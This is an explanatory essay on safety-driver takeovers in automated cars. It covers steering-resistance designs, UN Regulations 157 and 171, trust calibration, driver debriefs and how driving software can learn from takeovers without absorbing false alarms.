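- The car wrongly detects something in the neighbouring lane. It may then stop the driver from steering into an empty space.
- The car has missed a pedestrian ahead and has correctly detected a vehicle alongside. The system sees only the harm that the swerve would do, so it may hold the car on course towards the pedestrian.

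The last case is the most serious. To see when resisting the swerve would still be worthwhile, suppose that it has a 95% chance of hitting a vehicle alongside. Let *q* be the chance that the driver is avoiding a real hazard that the software has missed, and suppose that hitting this hazard would do 1,000 units of harm. For simplicity, assume that the car would certainly avoid the hazard by swerving and certainly hit it if the swerve were resisted.

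If the vehicle alongside is a motorcycle, and hitting it would also do 1,000 units of harm, the swerve does 950 units of harm on average. Resisting is better if *q* is below 0.95. If the vehicle is a car and the result would be a scrape that does 20 units of harm, the swerve does only 19 units on average, and resisting is better only if *q* is below 0.019.

The car cannot work out *q* from its own sensors, because the hazard is one that the sensors or the software have missed. A company could estimate *q* by re-simulating past takeovers in which the driver steered and counting how often the software had missed something. That estimate would be unreliable when the software is new, which is when a company most needs its safety drivers. Any resistance in a test vehicle should therefore be weak enough for a determined driver to overcome.

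People also dislike having the wheel resist them. In the motorcycle experiment, participants reported feeling less in control when it did, and the more their steering conflicted with the system's, the less they felt that the car understood what they wanted. This may matter less in a one-second emergency, but drivers may trust the car less after the wheel has resisted them even once.

For supervised Level 2 cars, UN Regulation 171 describes the assistance as operating "without limiting the driver's ability to intervene at any given time". This suits a car whose driver is always responsible. Resistance to the driver's input is easier to justify at Level 3, where the system is driving and the person may have just looked up from a screen.

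The rules for Level 3 and above may soon change. In June 2026, a UN forum approved a broader regulation on automated driving systems (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). According to a July 30 notice (United Nations, 2026), the regulation will be considered adopted unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months.

*UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a post on the law firm blog Inside Global Tech, describes the draft as requiring safeguards against foreseeable misuse, such as disabling the manual controls while the system is active. That would go much further than resisting a single dangerous input. The details may still change, because the working group plans to improve the provisions on deactivation, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS IWG*. Regulation 157 might also stop applying to some new cars,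 because a proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) would exempt lane-keeping systems approved under the new rules.

### A cut-in with a van alongside

Suppose a Level 3 car is driving itself at 25 m/s (56 mph) in the middle lane of a motorway. Another car, travelling at 20 m/s, cuts in from the left, 12 metres ahead. A van in the right-hand lane is travelling at the same speed as the Level 3 car, with its front bumper level with the Level 3 car's rear door.

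Regulation 157 requires the system to avoid a collision with a slower vehicle that cuts in, as long as that vehicle keeps its speed and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. The time to collision must also be more than

*v*/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

where *v* is the difference in speed in m/s. The regulation measures this time when the other car's front tyre is 0.3 metres over the lane marking. Here *v* is 5, so the limit is 0.77 seconds. The actual time to collision is 12/5, or 2.4 seconds, so the system has to cope. Ordinary braking of 3 m/s², starting 0.35 seconds later, would leave a gap of about 6 metres.

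The driver does not believe the car will brake, and swerves right. If the lanes are 3.5 metres wide, the car 1.9 and the van 2, there are 1.55 metres between the two vehicles. With a sideways acceleration of 3 m/s², they touch after about one second. To avoid this, the driver would have to start steering back equally hard within about 0.7 seconds. A warning that sounds only when the swerve begins would come too late for many drivers.

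If the car itself began steering back after 0.3 seconds, it would move only about 0.3 metres to the right and stay in its lane. The table compares the designs, including what would happen if the software had missed the car that cut in.

| Design | The software has detected the cut-in | The software has missed the cut-in |
|---|---|---|
| The display shows the other car and the planned braking | The driver may decide not to take over. | The missing symbol gives the driver a reason to act. |
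| The driver brakes and the car keeps steering | The car slows more than it needs to and stays clear of the van. | Braking at 6 m/s² avoids a collision, even if it starts a second late. |
| The driver swerves and a warning sounds | The car hits the van unless the driver steers back very quickly. | The same happens, and a driver who does steer back still has to brake. |
| The driver swerves and the car resists | The car stays in its lane and brakes. | The car stays in its lane and hits the slower car, unless the driver or the emergency braking system slows it down. |

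Braking works in both columns, so the driver does not need to know whether the software has detected the other car. A car that resists a swerve could therefore treat the swerve as a sign that the driver has seen a danger ahead, and brake while holding its lane. With the 12-metre gap in this example, this would prevent both collisions even if the software had never detected the car that cut in.

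## What should drivers and developers learn from an unnecessary takeover?

After an unnecessary takeover, a driver can learn how the car would have handled the situation only if someone shows them. Developers can learn that the car's behaviour worried a trained observer, but they should check whether that behaviour was wrong before training the software to change it.

Both kinds of learning can backfire. Drivers who hear that most of their takeovers were needless may wait too long next time, and software trained on false alarms may become too cautious.

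### Matching trust to what the car can do

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) defined "misuse" as relying too much on automation, which can lead people to monitor it badly, and "disuse" as rejecting automation that could have done the job. The distracted driver in Tempe misused the car's automation. Repeatedly taking over from a car that brakes reliably for stopped queues is an example of disuse.

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, trace the misuse and disuse of automation partly to trust. Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Overtrust leads to misuse, and distrust leads to disuse.

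Trust should also vary with the situation. Lee and See use "resolution" for how closely a person's trust follows differences in capability, and "specificity" for how far it is tied to a particular function or moment. A safety driver might rightly trust a car to stop for a queue in daylight but not to deal with a van merging from a slip road. Raising that driver's trust in the car as a whole would make their judgement about the van worse.

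A single unnecessary takeover does not show that a driver distrusts the car, because even a driver who judges its reliability accurately should take over when there is a small chance of a serious crash. It is stronger evidence of distrust if the driver takes over as readily in situations the car handles reliably as in those where it often fails.

Trust is also only one influence on what drivers do. For most of the 16 people in Jeevanandam and Jain's simulator study, the fitted models linked use of the automation to trust, perceived risk or both. A debrief could therefore raise a driver's trust without changing when they take over.

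### The outcome the driver never sees

People learn to trust automation mainly by watching it work. Lee and See point out that when automation carries out actions, such as controlling a pump, a person who has switched to manual control can no longer watch it work. They suggest this may partly explain why operators' trust did not fully recover in an earlier experiment after the automation became more reliable.

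A safety driver who brakes for a queue has the same problem. The car stops safely whether or not the takeover was necessary, so a driver who believed the car had missed the queue sees nothing to contradict that belief.

Drivers sometimes learn whether a takeover is necessary by not intervening. Flower, Calvert and Parkhurst (2024), in *Experiences of the Safety Operator Role in the MultiCAV Project*, interviewed the six safety operators of an automated minibus in Oxfordshire, England. At first the operators often took control because the bus drove close to the kerb. One said that he had always intervened when he thought it would hit the kerb, so perhaps he had never found out whether it would. In the last week of the first trial he didn't intervene, and "it didn't touch the kerb".

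That is a reasonable way to learn when the worst outcome is a scraped tyre, but not when the car could hit a pedestrian. The safety drivers Chu and colleagues interviewed in China had no "standard answer" for checking what they had learned on the road. Their companies usually paid less attention to whether they understood the car correctly once they were no longer novices.

### How trust changes after malfunctions and explanations

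In *The More You Know* (2019), Kraus, Scholz and colleagues measured trust repeatedly during simulated motorway drives in a Level 3 car. Participants played a tablet game while the car drove and overtook other vehicles. Some experienced a malfunction, in which the car gave a warning, slowed down and stopped at the roadside.

The first study had 31 participants, all of whom received takeover requests. The second had 47 participants, who received none. Some participants in the second study learned beforehand that reflections from large white surfaces, such as the side of a lorry, could confuse the sensors, and they experienced a malfunction during practice. The table shows average trust on a scale from 1 to 7.

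| Event | Before | Just after | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| First takeover request, first study | 5.52 | 5.28 | 5.52 |
| Unexplained malfunction, first study | 5.69 | 5.06 | 5.74 |
| Unexplained malfunction, second study | 5.60 | 5.13 | 5.55 |
| Malfunction explained beforehand, second study | 5.75 | 5.67 | 5.83 |

Trust fell after an unexplained malfunction and recovered once the car had driven well for a while. Trust did not fall significantly in the group that received the explanation, but that group had only 12 people, so this is weak evidence that trust did not fall at all. The warning about reflections did not significantly lower trust before the drive, which suggests that companies can tell drivers about a weakness without discouraging them from using the system.

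The practice malfunction alone probably does not explain the difference. Participants in the first study also experienced one in practice, without being told why, and their trust still fell when the malfunction happened again.

Trust did not always recover. After a second takeover request near the end of the first study, it fell from 5.86 to 5.47, and then to 5.27 at the final rating. However, participants had little time to regain confidence before the study ended.

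People's trust in an automated vehicle may depend more on how they see it drive than on general statements about safety. Avetisyan, Abolarin and colleagues (2025), in *The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust through Risk Perception*, showed 70 people videos of automated vehicles driving with and without errors. Beforehand, some participants received information that emphasised the risks of such vehicles, some received reassuring information and some received none. The vehicle's performance predicted trust, but the risk information did not. Participants watched a screen and could not take over, so the result may not apply to a driver who could be hurt.

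These experiments do not show how trust changes after a driver chooses to take over unnecessarily. In the study by Kraus and colleagues, the car prompted the takeovers. Neither study showed participants what the car would have done without a takeover and then measured how often they took over later.

### What a debrief could show

A debrief based on the vehicle log could show drivers what would have happened if they had not taken over. In the stopped-queue example, a reviewer would first ask what the driver expected to happen, then show when the car detected the queue, when it planned to brake and where it stopped in the re-simulation.

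The driver should also see how close the simulated car came to the last vehicle. Re-simulation can be wrong, so the reviewer should present a narrow miss as inconclusive, not as proof that the driver overreacted.

A replay of the driver's own takeover may work better than a lecture. The drivers in China told Chu and colleagues that they learned more from practice than from theory, and found visible hardware easier to understand than software. One driver felt satisfied when engineers fixed a fault he had reported, while another felt ignored because the car kept making the same mistake at the same junction. A debrief could also tell drivers what happened to the problems they reported.

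Each lesson applies only to the software version that was driving. In *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, a review of research on cars that interact with their drivers, Feng (2026) warns that a software update can make both the driver's and the car's past experience misleading. Feng also argues that researchers should judge whether trust has recovered by people's later choices as well as their immediate reactions. A company that introduces debriefs should therefore measure takeovers, including necessary ones that drivers failed to make, and not just ask drivers whether they feel more confident.

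### When reassurance makes drivers wait too long

The minibus operators' growing confidence also had a drawback. During the second trial, one operator described the bus going up on the kerb at a roundabout. He had not taken control immediately because the bus often drove close to the kerb and "usually corrects itself". Flower and colleagues report no safety incidents or near misses on either route, so the consequences seem to have been minor. But expecting the bus to correct itself could be much more dangerous if it were heading towards a person.

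Debriefs could produce the same belief faster. If they turned the cautious driver from the earlier comparison into the selective one, the driver would make about 900 fewer needless takeovers in 100,000 tense moments but miss about five more of the 100 real dangers. That would be worse overall unless the resulting crashes were minor.

The choice of which events to review matters as much as the accuracy of the verdicts. A company that reviews only takeovers can tell drivers whether each one was necessary, but not when they should have taken over and didn't. In the example with one real danger in 10,000 tense moments, the driver would hear "unnecessary" about 100 times for every "necessary". Even if every verdict were correct, the driver could reasonably conclude that waiting was nearly always safe.

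To avoid this, reviewers should include moments when the driver did not take over, both those where the car drove badly and those where it handled the situation. They could also stage failures on a test track, where a late reaction does no harm. The purpose is to help drivers tell safe moments from dangerous ones by comparing examples, not to persuade them to wait.

A company could test this by randomly assigning drivers to debriefs on takeovers alone, debriefs on a mixture of events, or no debriefs. It would then test the drivers on a track or in a simulator and count both needless takeovers and missed failures. If it counted only needless takeovers, it might choose the form of debrief that led drivers to miss the most failures.

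### Whether to act and how to act

The driver in the Mountain View collision could learn from a debrief that the minivan would have avoided the merging car, but this claim depends on Waymo's simulation, and hearing it might make him slower to act next time. He could also learn that he steered into a lane without knowing it was clear. That is true whatever the software would have done, and he can act on it without trusting the car any more than before.

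Reviewers should start with how the driver took over. They might ask whether the driver braked before steering, checked the next lane and braked no harder than necessary. Drivers can practise these skills even when the takeover was justified.

Some advice on how to act can also prevent false alarms. In the queue example, a driver who keeps a foot over the brake can wait, without taking more risk, to see whether the car slows down.

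This argument is based on how takeovers work, not on an experiment comparing the two kinds of feedback. Its weakness is that a frightened driver may forget the advice. The minibus operators' trainer thought most people's natural way of taking back control was the right one, and they usually braked. But the driver in Mountain View swerved, so companies should not rely on drivers' instincts in an emergency.

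At a minimum, California law requires test drivers to learn the system's limits, which helps them decide whether to take over, and to practice recovering from hazardous situations, which helps them take over safely. Companies could use debriefs to keep drivers' knowledge and skills up to date.

Training varies widely. The six minibus operators, all experienced bus drivers, spent a morning in a classroom and shared two or three hours of off-road training and four hours on the route. They took no formal test, but each had to complete at least two laps in the driving seat. In China, training lasted from a few weeks to several months. One driver there had to pass three exams, which he said about half his group failed.

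The minibus operators learned the rule "if in doubt, take back control". Once they were on the road, their trainer also encouraged them to relax and intervene less often. Drivers can follow both pieces of advice if they know which situations should no longer cause doubt, but they can't learn that from a general instruction to relax.

### Blame and performance targets

The companies in the study by Chu and colleagues commonly judged safety drivers by mileage, working hours and accident rate. Two-thirds of the drivers thought their company assigned responsibility unfairly. One company held experienced drivers responsible for crashes caused by the novices they had trained.

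Some companies accepted full responsibility for a collision if the software was driving and nobody had intervened. This protects drivers from blame for the software's mistakes, but it also gives them a reason not to intervene when a crash is imminent. One driver said he would intervene anyway, partly because he was not sure the company would keep its word. Another said he did not know what his colleagues would do.

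Interviews cannot show whether blame changes what drivers do in the last second before a crash. Drivers may be reluctant to admit that they would let a crash happen, and those who intend to intervene may freeze. Blame seems more likely to affect decisions that drivers have time to think about, such as whether to let the car continue through an awkward but slow manoeuvre.

A target for fewer unnecessary takeovers would be especially risky because drivers can meet it more easily by intervening less overall than by judging situations better. The company would notice the improvement immediately but might not notice the added danger until the car failed. Debriefs should therefore stay separate from pay and discipline, except when a driver was distracted or broke clear rules. Otherwise, drivers would also have a reason to change their account of why they took over.

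### When software learns from a takeover

Developers can train driving software to imitate what people do after they take over. For each moment shortly before a takeover, the software learns to reproduce the path the car actually followed, including the driver's correction. If the driver braked for no good reason, this trains the software to brake needlessly.

Suppose a fleet passes 1,000 pedestrians standing near a crossing. In five cases, the pedestrian steps out, the software fails to respond and the driver brakes. In another 50, the driver brakes although the pedestrian stays on the pavement and the software is driving properly. If engineers label all 55 takeovers as software errors, 50 of those labels (91%) will train the software to brake for people who are not crossing. If they train it only on takeovers, the training data will leave out the other 945 cases, in which driving on was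 right.

Needless caution can also cause crashes. Drivers told Chu and colleagues that cars programmed to be very cautious about avoiding collisions were slow and stopped easily, which made other vehicles more likely to rear-end them.

Researchers have recently tried to learn from takeovers without copying them exactly. In *Improving While Deployed*, Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026) used 11,162 takeovers from vehicles driving in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. Because drivers sometimes intervene unnecessarily or too late, they generated alternative paths for each moment in the six seconds before a takeover. Some paths moved the driver's correction up to 2.5 seconds earlier, while others were the software's own plans or variations on those plans. A separate model scored the paths, and the best one replaced the recorded path only if its score was clearly higher. The recorded path was replaced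 for about 34% of the moments.

If the software's own plans stay among the options, the scoring model can select the original plan when it was sound and the driver's correction was unnecessary.

The researchers tested three versions of the software in 587 difficult scenes reconstructed from other takeovers. The original succeeded in 70.9% of them, the version that imitated drivers directly in 75.3%, and the version trained with the new method in 81.6%. Direct imitation therefore helped overall, despite the flawed takeovers. It did slightly worse than the original when another vehicle cut in, but only by about five scenes out of 245.

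These results do not show that the method removes the effect of false alarms. When training the scoring model, the researchers treated every recorded path that led to a takeover as undesirable, without checking whether the takeover was necessary. Success in the tests depended mainly on avoiding collisions, so a car that slowed down needlessly could still pass. A fuller test would also include ordinary scenes where the car should keep going.

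Research on robots suggests another reason for caution. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) studied eight people supervising simulated robot arms. People tended to intervene when the robot had made no progress for a while, rather than in response to a single bad action, and their corrections were often worse than the best available action. The researchers therefore gave the learning software a bonus for trying what people did, but kept the bonus from also rewarding the actions that had led to the intervention. The bonus has less influence as people intervene less.

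A driver approaching a queue has to act before the failure is obvious, unlike someone helping a robot arm that is already stuck. The bonus's influence also might not fade in cars. If drivers kept taking over from software that no longer needed help, their false alarms would keep influencing it.

Learning from consumer cars is even harder. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) notes that methods of this kind work well only when an expert intervenes consistently, which developers cannot expect from an average driver. One owner may brake out of fear and another for comfort, but the software would receive the same signal from both.

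### Filtering out false alarms without losing real warnings

Engineers can try to remove false alarms before training. *DRARL* (2025) describes a method for checking whether the software's driving explains each disengagement. If it does, the method creates similar situations in simulation and trains the software on them. If no such reason is found, the method classes the disengagement as "casual" and leaves the software unchanged. In tests on real robotaxi disengagements, the method accurately identified reasons related to the software's driving, but a filter like this can still miss a real reason.

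Suppose that engineers re-simulate the 55 takeovers near the crossing. They correctly discard 48 of the 50 false alarms but also discard one of the five real dangers, perhaps because the simulated pedestrian steps back soon enough to avoid a collision. Six takeovers remain, and four of them show real dangers. The training data now contain far fewer false alarms, but a fifth of the real dangers are gone. The lost case may be particularly valuable, since the driving software may miss the same danger that the simulator missed.

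A filter that keeps only simulated collisions would discard even more, including near misses and most of the 69 takeovers in Google's first report.

Sorting takeovers is safer than deleting them. Engineers can use clear software errors to correct the software, and clear false alarms as examples of when to keep driving. They can set the uncertain cases aside for human review and run them again when the simulator improves. They should also check a random sample of the clear false alarms, because otherwise nobody would notice if the filter discarded real dangers.

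To do this, they need records that separate what the software planned from what the driver did. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, recommends recording both, along with the trigger for the intervention, the outcome and what happened when the system resumed control.

The survey also warns that interventions can fall even as failures increase, so fewer interventions do not necessarily mean a better system. Misreading the numbers is a particular risk if a company debriefs its drivers and retrains its software at the same time, because a fall in takeovers could then mean that the car drives better or that the drivers are waiting longer to intervene. The company could find out which by running the new software on old takeovers that were clearly necessary and testing the drivers separately with staged failures.
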